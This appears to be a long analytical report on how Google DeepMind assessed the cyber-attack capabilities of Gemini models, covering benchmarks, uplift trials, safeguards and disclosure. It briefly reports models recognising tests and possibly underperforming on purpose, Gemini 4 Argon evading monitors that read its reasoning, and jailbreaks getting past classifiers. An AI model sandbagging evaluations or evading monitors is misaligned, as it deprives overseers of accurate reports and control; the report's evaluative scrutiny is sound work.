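DeepMind needed this result because its earlier argument no longer worked. In June 2025, Google had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the critical level because it failed many of the hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro failed only one, so its v1 score could have come from a model just above the alert threshold or one far beyond it.

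A model can score both 11 out of 12 and 0 out of 13 if it completes individual steps only occasionally. If it succeeds at any given step 10% of the time, it would almost certainly solve a one-step challenge at least once in 75 attempts. A four-step attack would succeed on 0.01% of attempts (0.1⁴), so the chance of even one success in 75 attempts would be less than 1%. If the success rate on each step rose to 50%, the chance of solving the four-step attack would be about 99%. The v2 score could therefore stay at zero for a while and then rise quickly.

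The v2 result is strong evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out attacks like these by itself. It is weaker evidence about uplift, which is what the critical level concerns. If an attack has four stages that take equal effort, a model that completes the first three without human effort but fails at the fourth scores zero. A skilled attacker who does the fourth stage by hand would still need only a quarter of the original effort. DeepMind did not publish how far the model got in each challenge, which would have helped show how much uplift it provides.

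The verdict that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the critical level was easier to accept because the model also failed many of the individual tasks. Gemini 3 Pro was probably below that level too, but the published evidence is less conclusive.

A model can also score zero because it recognises a test and deliberately does badly. DeepMind ran automated checks for this in every risk area and found no examples. Its staff also read transcripts by hand, but only from the tests for machine learning research and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend), not from the cyber tests. Some of those transcripts showed Gemini 3 Pro recognising that its environment was artificial. Nothing suggests that it held back on the cyber tests, but DeepMind checked them less thoroughly.

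Google released Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards as a precaution. The model was supposed to refuse requests when the answer would concretely help with an attack. It could still analyse published exploits, explain how to write secure code, and answer general questions about offensive security if they named no target and the information was easy to find online.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which DeepMind built on Gemini 3 Pro, did better than its predecessor on the cyber tests. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it passed the alert threshold but in DeepMind's judgment did not provide the uplift required for the critical level.

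The card includes no cyber score, though DeepMind did give figures in other areas. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which a human reference solution scores 1, the average score rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. DeepMind referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of its tests, but it had published that report three months earlier, so the report has no results for the new model. In July 2026, it was still the only full safety report on Google DeepMind's page about the framework.

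The missing score matters because the whole argument for Gemini 3 Pro depended on v2. An "increase in cyber capabilities" could mean that the model solved the last hard v1 challenge, solved the same challenges more reliably, or completed its first simulated attacks. Completing simulated attacks would have brought it much closer to the critical level.

DeepMind also tested the model in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power on each answer. After accounting for the cost of running the model, DeepMind found that this mode did considerably worse than the ordinary one. Suppose an ordinary attempt costs $5 and succeeds one time in 20, while a Deep Think attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten. Deep Think is then twice as reliable, but each success costs $500 on average instead of $100. Unlike in this example, the extra computing power did not appear to make Gemini 3.1 Pro more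 capable. This suggests that a rich attacker could not have made the model much more dangerous simply by paying for longer thinking.

Eight months after its June 2025 forecast, Google still judged that no model had reached the critical level, so the forecast looked too early. It is hard to assess, though, because the definition of the level changed during those months.

The new definition made a difference in another risk area, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind had been unsure whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level there, but later concluded that it had not. Under the revised framework, DeepMind placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold. In cyber, the alert stayed in place under both definitions.

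### The Flash models in between

Google's next general-purpose models came from its cheaper Flash line. According to the Japanese Mynavi News article *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026), Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. The Pro model did not appear, and in July Google said only that it was still testing it. The Flash line had reached version 3.8 by 2 September, the date of that model's card in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

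If Argon is only approaching the critical level, the Flash models are probably further from it. The blogger thezvi finds Argon much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in essentially every respect. Argon also beat 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version for security work, in a test of breaking into live websites.

About seven months passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, compared with about three between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so one would expect a bigger step between the published verdicts on these flagship models. Progress inside Google was not necessarily sudden, since the company was already using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally in the spring.

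### What Argon can do

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 as a model for programming, office work and cyber defence. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Google as saying that it trained Argon to be very good at defence and that the model can find, validate and patch critical software vulnerabilities by itself. An attacker also has to find a vulnerability and check that it is real, but then writes an exploit instead of a patch.

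Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, a test of repairing security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 had the same score, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was one percentage point lower. This suggests that Argon understands flaws well. But the test does not cover getting into a network or staying hidden, so it provides little evidence of how close Argon is to the critical level.

The comparison with 3.8 Flash Cyber is more relevant. It used a test from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, in which a model investigates live web systems without seeing their source code. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Argon was better than 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping possible entry points, finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they could be exploited. These tasks are mainly part of reconnaissance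 and weaponisation, which together accounted for more than half the cost of an average attack in Rodriguez and colleagues' survey. However, these are Google's internal results and cover only the early part of an attack.

Argon can also write up to 1 million tokens (short pieces of text) in a single response, up from 64,000 for earlier models. Google says this lets it think and write for hundreds of thousands of tokens in one run. Earlier Gemini models often lost track of what they were doing in long tasks, so the higher limit could help with attacks that have many stages, depending on how well the model keeps to a plan for that long.

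### Approaching the level or at it?

Google published its assessment in a safety report that accompanied the model card. According to the report's summary, as quoted by thezvi, Google saw a "significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models in the areas its framework covers, and it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1. The same sentence covers two other thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for models that can evade human oversight.

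Literally, "approaching" the level means being near it, which is weaker than DeepMind's usual label for models that might already have reached a level. thezvi reads the verdict more strongly, writing that Argon's capabilities are "potentially crossing key thresholds".

Google adds to the ambiguity by writing that the cyber level indicates "a potential for significant uplift of threat actors pursuing high-impact cyberattacks". This could describe Argon, in which case the model may already be able to give attackers that kind of help, or it could only define the level, in which case Argon may not have reached it. Google could have removed the doubt by stating separately whether it could rule out that Argon had reached the level.

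The difference matters under Google's rules, because only a model at the critical level needs a full safety case before release, but it matters less for judging the trend. Google was confident that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro were below the level, and it did not express the same confidence about Argon. Argon is probably the closest any Gemini model has come to the level, given that change, the stated increase in capability and the limited first release.

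Google could still revise its view in either direction. Its doubts about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and weapons of mass destruction disappeared after further analysis. But Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and if it held back when it noticed a cyber test, its scores would understate its true ability. thezvi finds evidence both for and against test recognition affecting the results.

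thezvi does not think that Argon is dangerous enough to raise major alarms, but complains that many of the scores in the report come without the context needed to interpret them. Google also switches between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the point of comparison, in a way that always lets Argon win. Such comparisons make it harder to tell how large the step up in capability was.

### The safeguards

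Google protects Argon with several layers of safeguards, which thezvi summarises. During training, Google filters the data and teaches the model which requests to refuse. During use, separate classifiers check for misuse, detectors look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, and fixed rules search for known patterns, such as those of malicious software. Other monitors read the model's written reasoning. After release, Google watches for deliberate misuse and acts against the accounts responsible.

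According to thezvi, Argon can often get around the monitors that read its reasoning when it has an incentive to, although doing so makes it worse at difficult tasks. A serious cyberattack is a difficult task, so this weakness may be less useful to attackers than it sounds.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate cyber chapters on how much misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Both tests are necessary because a classifier might catch every ordinary request for malware and still miss one that a user has disguised as a programming exercise. Google describes its safeguards vaguely to protect trade secrets. The vagueness may also make the safeguards harder to evade, but it prevents outsiders from judging how much risk remains.

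### Two weeks of restricted access

On 30 September, Google gave Argon only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. These defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails so that they could use its full abilities. Google's verdict concerns the model without mitigations, so in this respect their version is close to the one that worried Google. The main protection against its misuse is limiting who gets access.

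Google said it would use the time to improve the guardrails with feedback from early testers. It was also taking part in a voluntary process that gives the US government access to models before release. The Indian Express suggests that Google was also cautious because it wanted to avoid a conflict with the government like the one Anthropic had over its Mythos models. The restricted release is therefore imperfect evidence of how dangerous Google thought Argon was.

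The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, companies, scientists and consumers. Paying users of the Gemini app got access the same day (Riley, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers*). Dragan and Popa (2026) also explained Google's approach to the model's safety and security that day, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Popa had earlier worked on the attack-chain framework behind the key skills benchmark.

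Thirteen days is a short head start for defenders. They can scan important systems and report the flaws they find, but maintainers have to write patches and every user has to install them, which can take months. The head start probably did more to help Google test its guardrails than to make the world's software safer, and the wider public's safety depends mostly on how well those guardrails work.

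Price is unlikely to keep attackers away. At Google's introductory price of $10 per million output tokens, 75 attempts at an attack would cost $750 even if each one used the full 1 million tokens, plus the cost of the text the model reads. The output cost doubles to $1,500 after the introductory period. In Rodriguez and colleagues' survey, weaponisation alone cost an average of $206,700.

Google published its assessment sooner for Argon than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first model card came three weeks after the public could use the model. DeepMind's list of model cards dates Argon's card 13 October, the day of the wide release. Trusted defenders already had the model by then, so the public could not check the assessment before people outside Google started using Argon. The list still gave 13 October as the date of Argon's card after DeepMind updated another model's card on 5 November, so Google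 does not seem to have revised its published summary of the verdict in the first three weeks.

### The verdicts since Gemini 2.5 Pro

The table covers the flagship models and Deep Think. Argon's score comes from a test of repairing flaws, so it is not comparable with the others.

| Model | Date of results | Benchmark | Score | Verdict on Cyber Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Key skills v1, hard | 6/12 | Alert threshold passed, critical level not reached |
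| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Key skills v1, hard (revised) | 4/12 | Alert threshold passed, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Key skills v1, hard | 11/12 | Alert threshold passed, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Key skills v2 | 0/13 | Same assessment as above |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Additional cyber tests | Better than Gemini 3 Pro, no figure in the model card | Alert threshold passed, critical level not reached |
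| Gemini 4 Argon | September–October 2026 | CWE-bench v1 (repairing flaws) | 68% | Google "cannot rule out" that the unmitigated model is approaching the critical level |

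## How much do the scores say about help to a real attacker?

DeepMind's scores are good evidence that Gemini models got better at hacking exercises, but much weaker evidence of how much the models would help a real attacker. That also depends on how often the models fail, who has to check their work and how well the target defends itself.

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. RAND ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues report that AI did not clearly help people complete whole attacks. A few months later, newer AI agents solved the same challenges with almost no human help, so that result may already be out of date.

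### One success in how many attempts?

Because DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, a score depends on how many attempts the model gets. If each of N attempts has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of solving the challenge is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. At a 2% chance per attempt, that is 18% with 10 attempts, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200, although the model's ability is the same in all three cases.

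Google DeepMind gave its models very different numbers of attempts. The table shows how a hypothetical model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at each of the 12 hard challenges would do with each of those numbers of attempts.

| Attempts per challenge | Gemini models that got this many | Chance of solving a given challenge | Expected score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30 | 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Pro | 18–45% | 2.2–5.5 |
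| 50 | 2.5 Deep Think (hard challenges) | 64% | 7.6 |
| 75 | 3 Pro | 78% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 Pro | 87% | 10.4 |
| 200 | 2.5 Flash | 98% | 11.8 |

Google DeepMind says it gave newer models more attempts so it could get a better signal on difficult tasks they rarely complete. That helps it find the limits of the newest model, but it makes the improvement since Gemini 2.0 look larger than it was. It could also make 2.5 Flash look closer to 2.5 Pro than it is. The jump from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro isn't inflated this way, since 3 Pro had fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro.

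The table probably exaggerates the effect, because real challenges differ in difficulty. If the model succeeded on 4% of attempts at six challenges and could never solve the other six, its average would still be 2%. With 200 attempts at each challenge, it would almost certainly solve the first six, but more attempts could not raise its score above six.

The main argument for the rule is that a patient attacker also retries. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can install a copy on their own computer, run the model on it 200 times and keep the one exploit that works, without the eventual victim noticing any of the failures.

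Retrying is riskier on a live network. If 2% of attempts succeed and 5% of the failures alert the defenders, the chance of succeeding before an alert is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%, even with unlimited retries. "Solved at least once" is therefore a poor measure for moving through a monitored network, though it is reasonable for writing exploits.

Google could serve both purposes by publishing the number of successful attempts along with the number of solved challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which succeeded on about 16% of its attempts. Google also gave success rates for some of its 2025 tests of stealth and situational awareness. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 42% of 50 attempts at a challenge in which it had to give itself access to more tools. For the key skills benchmark, Google published only the number of solved challenges.

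### How much can 12 hard challenges settle?

If the 12 hard challenges were a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 6 would be consistent with solving between roughly 25% and 75% of the pool, using a standard 95% interval. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 would be consistent with solving between about 65% and 99%. DeepMind would need almost 100 challenges to estimate the success rate of a model that solves half of the pool to within ten percentage points either way.

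Although the two ranges overlap, the improvement between these models was probably real, because both faced largely the same challenges. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro solved the six that its predecessor had solved and five more. If the two models were equally likely to solve each challenge, five differences would all favor the same model only about 6% of the time. But Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

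Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 on the simulated whole attacks in v2 is strong evidence that it couldn't reliably carry out those attacks. If it made 75 attempts at each, it failed all 975 times. A model with the same chance of success on all 13 would be unlikely to fail every time unless that chance was below about 0.3% per attempt. The score is weaker evidence about other attacks, just as Gemini 1.5 Pro's zero on the 13 Hack The Box challenges was.

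All these ranges understate the uncertainty because DeepMind did not choose its challenges at random. It looked for tasks that matched attackers' bottlenecks and worked with a single outside company. More challenges from the same source would reduce the role of luck but wouldn't correct a flaw they all share. For example, if none of them has a human defender, adding more won't show how the model copes with one.

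With so few challenges, a faulty one also has a large effect on the score. Google DeepMind therefore checks samples of its transcripts for spurious failures. For Gemini 3 Pro, its staff used Gemini to look for 12 types of problem, including hallucinations, misused tools and error messages from the test environment, and inspected some transcripts by hand.

### From a solved challenge to a cheaper attack

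A solved challenge can correspond to a large saving for an attacker or almost none.

Suppose a task costs an attacker $4,000 in expert labour, which is about two days' work at the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed. If each attempt by the model costs *c*, checking the result costs *v* and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost per success is (*c* + *v*)/*p*. The table uses assumed values of $10 for *c* and about $62.50 for *v*, the cost of 15 minutes of an expert's time.

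| Success rate per attempt | Automatic check | 15-minute check by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500 (8 times cheaper) | $3,625 (1.1 times cheaper) |
| 50% | $20 (200 times cheaper) | $145 (28 times cheaper) |

With 75 attempts, the model would probably solve the corresponding challenge in all four cases. DeepMind would then record the same result for a model that barely reduces the attacker's cost for the task and for one that nearly eliminates it.

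Capture-the-flag challenges always have an automatic check, because the flag is either right or wrong. Some real tasks do too, such as writing an exploit, which an attacker can test on a copy of the target's software. But if the model writes a report on which of a bank's employees can approve payments, someone has to verify it. The key skills benchmark is therefore probably a better proxy for savings on tool development than for savings on reconnaissance.

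The benchmark also leaves out work other than hacking, such as negotiating with extortion victims and laundering the ransom. If such work makes up 30% of an extortion gang's costs, a model that does all the hacking for free makes the whole operation only 3.3 times cheaper.

Some of these problems can make the scores understate the danger. The scores leave out partial progress and don't measure whether a model makes a beginner confident enough to try an attack. They are most useful at the extremes, since a model that fails nearly every challenge probably can't help a skilled attacker much, and one that reliably completes whole attacks almost certainly can. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both fell between those extremes.

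### Targets that don't fight back

Some of DeepMind's challenges require the model to avoid setting off security software. Real organisations also have people who notice a strange login and disconnect the machine. They can change passwords during an attack, so any the attacker has stolen stop working.

Other testers have the same problem. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. According to AISI, these networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. Success therefore shows that a model can exploit a weakly defended company once someone has given it access to the company's network.

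AISI's ranges avoid one weakness of DeepMind's scoring because they give credit for partial progress. One of them, *The Last Ones*, is a simulated attack on a company network in which the model has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, with credit for each milestone. A model that completes seven milestones therefore scores higher than one that completes none, whereas both would score zero on DeepMind's v2 benchmark.

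The same paper describes runs of up to 100 million tokens. DeepMind allowed Gemini models before 3 Pro only 40 steps per attempt, so its older results may partly reflect that limit.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter attacks. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. That would make it harder to compare models tested at different times, unless testers kept the same team of defenders or used an automated one. But tests without defenders give precise scores on a question that matters less as models improve.

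Defenders can use AI too. An attack that becomes twice as fast may be no more successful if the target also detects it twice as fast. Tests of offence alone don't measure this effect. Google's cost model doesn't fully capture it either, because it compares an attacker with AI to one without it.

### Better harnesses

Missing defenders make a model look more dangerous than it is, but a weak harness has the opposite effect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the harness around a leading model. They refined its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

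AISI's best harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. If the cost of running a model is proportional to the number of tokens, the same model reached that rate at about an eighth of the cost. AISI concludes that current tests may underestimate what models can do.

A criminal group could spend two weeks on a harness too, then use it on many targets. Google DeepMind's own harness makes the model review what it has observed and check its strategy before each action, and lets it retry up to five times when it produces an invalid command. That is a sensible design, but DeepMind doesn't report how much a specialised harness would improve Gemini's results. It is also unclear whether the gain from a better harness would outweigh the effect of live defenders, and there is no good reason to assume that the two errors cancel out.

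### A trial with and without AI

RAND's trial avoids some of these problems because it measured what people achieved. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of different skill levels worked on three attack chains involving networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND gave a randomly chosen half of them access to AI. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

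Aguirre and colleagues compared how many people completed attacks with and without AI, and found mostly statistically insignificant differences. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Novices who completed an attack did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed weren't statistically significant.

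The trial was small, so its statistically insignificant result does not show that AI made no difference. The result is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. For example, if the trial had 40 novices in each group and 30% of those without AI completed the easiest attack, an 18-point gain would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The true effect could then be slightly negative or as large as 39 points.

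The speed estimates are hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some weaker participants finish slowly instead of giving up, which would make its help look smaller than it was. Taken at face value, though, both estimates are far below the tenfold reduction in time in Google's old definition of the critical level. Working 2.2 times faster saves 55% of the time, and a tenfold reduction requires saving 90%.

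AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack chain. The researchers suggest that it gave novices basic skills, motivation or both, so they carried on. A benchmark on which a model works alone can't detect that kind of uplift. This uplift matters less for the skilled groups that Google had in mind in early 2025 than for the number of beginners who become attackers.

The trial doesn't directly test Google's verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND's summary gives only combined results for all the models, so it doesn't show whether Gemini helped more or less than the others. The participants also used models with guardrails, while Google's verdicts are about a model without mitigations. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-up messages to get answers.

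### From chatbots to agents

Participants in the trial used the models as chatbots and had eight hours to work on the challenges. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on its own. With Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The people running it used simple prompts without any real cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

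This test of agents had no comparison group, so it was not a second uplift trial. But a comparison group would have added little, since RAND already knew that almost nobody could complete the harder challenges without an agent. The result shows that an estimate of uplift can become outdated within months if the model or the harness improves. Because the researchers changed both at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

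This result can't be applied directly to Gemini, because the researchers used Anthropic's models and don't report a Gemini result. But DeepMind tests Gemini as an agent that runs its own commands, which is much closer to this set-up than to a chatbot. The later study therefore gives more reason to take agent scores seriously than the first trial did.

One of the agents found traces that a different model had left in the target system and used them to save time. The researchers warn that real attackers' agents could do the same on systems that nobody has fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Leftover traces can also make a model score too high if testers don't reset the system before each attempt.

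### Who gets the most help?

The RAND trial is weak evidence that novices benefit more, but a large hacking competition suggests the opposite. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event on the Hack The Box platform with 36 challenges. The analysis covers 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The AI teams completed significantly more challenges.

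IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. But teams registered to compete either with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill, preparation or motivation. RAND's trial has far fewer participants but avoids this problem by assigning AI at random.

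Skill at using AI may explain part of the disagreement. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied an in-person contest and found that people with little hacking experience but a lot of AI experience scored competitively. Participants with moderate hacking experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. A trial that sorts people only by hacking skill could therefore find a small average benefit even if AI greatly helps those who know how to use it.

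Many teams in that contest had planned to work alongside the AI but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Participants also expected less of AI after the contest than before it. If attackers delegate in the same way, a model's score when working alone is a better guide to uplift, because the human adds less.

The most relevant evidence for Google's threshold would be a randomised trial with experienced attackers, an unguarded Gemini model and a good agent harness. Neither the two RAND studies nor the competitions meet all three conditions. Such a trial would be expensive and would still have to use simulated targets.

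### What outside testers found

Google hired outside groups to test Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks. The groups had no access to the model's internals, but they could turn its safety filters down or off. They designed their own methods and wrote their own reports. Google's experts then reviewed the results and decided how serious they were.

The cyber testers built simulated company networks with realistic vulnerabilities and tried to include complications such as noisy data, missing information or defences that worked against the model. They looked for better performance at skills such as finding vulnerabilities or deceiving people, and for "throughput uplift", Google's term for speeding up repetitive work so that an attacker can do more of it. Throughput uplift is close to the cost savings that the critical level was about, but Google's own benchmark doesn't measure it directly.

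The published finding is much less informative than the tests. Google writes that the testers considered Gemini 2.5 Pro capable at cybersecurity tasks and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it gives no scores and doesn't name the groups. The comparison skips Gemini 2.0, so it can't confirm the jump from 2.0 that triggered the alert. The testers also used the 6 May preview version, not the final model.

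Google DeepMind says outside tests informed its verdict that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level. The testers found that the model was weaker on hard tasks, which supports the verdict, but without numbers it is impossible to tell how strongly.

AISI's published figures can't be used to rank Gemini. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, with models released up to October 2025, but AISI says the report describes general trends and isn't meant to compare particular models or developers. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% on average. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience.

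The models were much less successful at longer attacks. In one AISI range with nine flags, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three but seldom the second or third. Google found a similar pattern with Gemini 3 Pro, which did well on individual tasks but failed every complete attack. Because two organisations found the same weakness in late 2025 using different tests, Gemini's score of zero is less likely to be only peculiar to DeepMind's challenges.

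That weakness soon became much smaller in some other companies' models. In later AISI tests, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10. AISI, which had previously tested an older version of Mythos Preview, notes that abilities can jump between versions of the same model. This is a good reason to be cautious about outside tests of a preview, such as those of the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview.

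### The dispute over the late model card

Outsiders can't check Google's verdicts until Google publishes them. On 9 April 2025, Nolan and Kahn pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro about two weeks earlier without a model card.

Google promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where Google could responsibly disclose them. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

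A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the journalists that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information and model cards was "forthcoming". The spokesperson had first given this answer on 2 April, two weeks before the first card came out.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, called it disappointing that companies' safety reporting was not keeping pace with their releases. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared this to selling a car first and looking into its safety later. Google said it did the tests before the release. If so, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, but it still fits the position of the public, who had to trust those tests without seeing them.

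Whether Google broke its White House promise depends partly on timing. The promise, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, required a report but set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still fulfilled it. But a late report would defeat much of the promise's purpose, because people need to know about a model's risks while they are using it. OpenAI also published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after the release, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

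Google also didn't answer when the journalists asked whether it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British or American government institutes for testing. It had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. In Seoul, companies had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but were supposed to share those details with their home governments. So Google could legitimately keep some test details from the public, but saying whether it had given the model to either institute would hardly have revealed anything sensitive.

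### What remains unpublished

The model cards and reports that followed still leave out much of what an outsider would need to check Google's verdicts:

- the score or other evidence that marks the alert threshold for cyber
- the amount of expected harm that Google considers "severe"
- success rates per attempt, and scores for each of the four key skills
- how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each v2 challenge
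- the cost estimates for past attacks and for the share that AI could automate
- the names of the outside cyber testers and their numerical results

Google has good reason to keep the challenges secret, because published solutions could end up in a model's training data. That reason doesn't apply to most of the list. Publishing the success rates and the alert threshold would do little to help an attacker, and it would let outsiders judge whether Google's conclusions follow from its results. Google DeepMind wrote in November 2025 that it hoped to publish more about v2.

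### Why other companies' labels don't line up

OpenAI and Anthropic also assess the cyber abilities of their models, but their labels don't correspond to Google's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. One way to reach "Critical" is to find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many well-protected, critical systems without human help.

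Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold in 2025. It listed cyber operations as an ability that the company would keep testing and might need to restrict. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 that May because of the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

By August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's alert threshold for cyber, OpenAI had placed GPT-5 below High, and Anthropic had no cyber level for Claude to reach. These labels alone don't show that Gemini was the most dangerous of the three. Google's alert is a warning set below its critical level, and OpenAI's scale had no corresponding mark below High. A model with Gemini's abilities could have set off an alert at Google and received no special cyber label at the other two companies.

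OpenAI's definitions also describe what a model can do, while Google's current one depends on how much more harm attackers would do with it. A model that automatically finds flaws useful to attackers could meet OpenAI's definition of High even if defenders fix most of them before anyone causes severe damage. A model that gives skilled attackers good advice could reach Google's level without automating any attacks.

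Decisions about access are somewhat easier to compare. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and Google initially gave Gemini 4 Argon only to trusted defenders. But these decisions also reflect each company's safeguards, commercial interests and relations with governments. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on standard measures of uplift and that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all ran the same trial, outsiders could compare how much their models help attackers without reconciling three sets of labels.

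## What do the real vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep show?

Google's searches for unknown flaws in real software are a useful check on Gemini's test scores, because capture-the-flag challenges are always built with a way in and real software may not have one. Google's best-known tool for these searches is Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In the autumn of 2024, Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. In August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software.

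These finds show that a Gemini model with expert-built tools could find vulnerabilities, an expensive part of an attack, well before Google raised its cyber alert. They don't contradict Google's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 were below Cyber Uplift Level 1, because an attacker who has found a flaw still has to exploit it and carry out the rest of the attack. That explanation was weaker by 2026, when Google's newer models could also write working exploits.

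### Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, which Project Zero started in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) say Naptime was meant to have language models search for flaws as systematically as a human security researcher does. They criticise the 2024 test CyberSecEval 2 for making the task unrealistically hard. In that test, a model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with an input that would break it, with no room to reason and no chance to try anything out. A human researcher would form a guess, test it and revise it many times.

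Naptime gave the model four tools for working in that way:

- a code browser, which shows any function and every place where the program uses it
- a Python interpreter, for calculations and for building complicated inputs
- a debugger, which runs the program, pauses it and shows what is in its memory
- a reporter, with which the model claims success or gives up

When the model reports success, Naptime checks whether the program really crashed, because a language model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist. The researchers also built the target programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't, so subtle errors become visible crashes.

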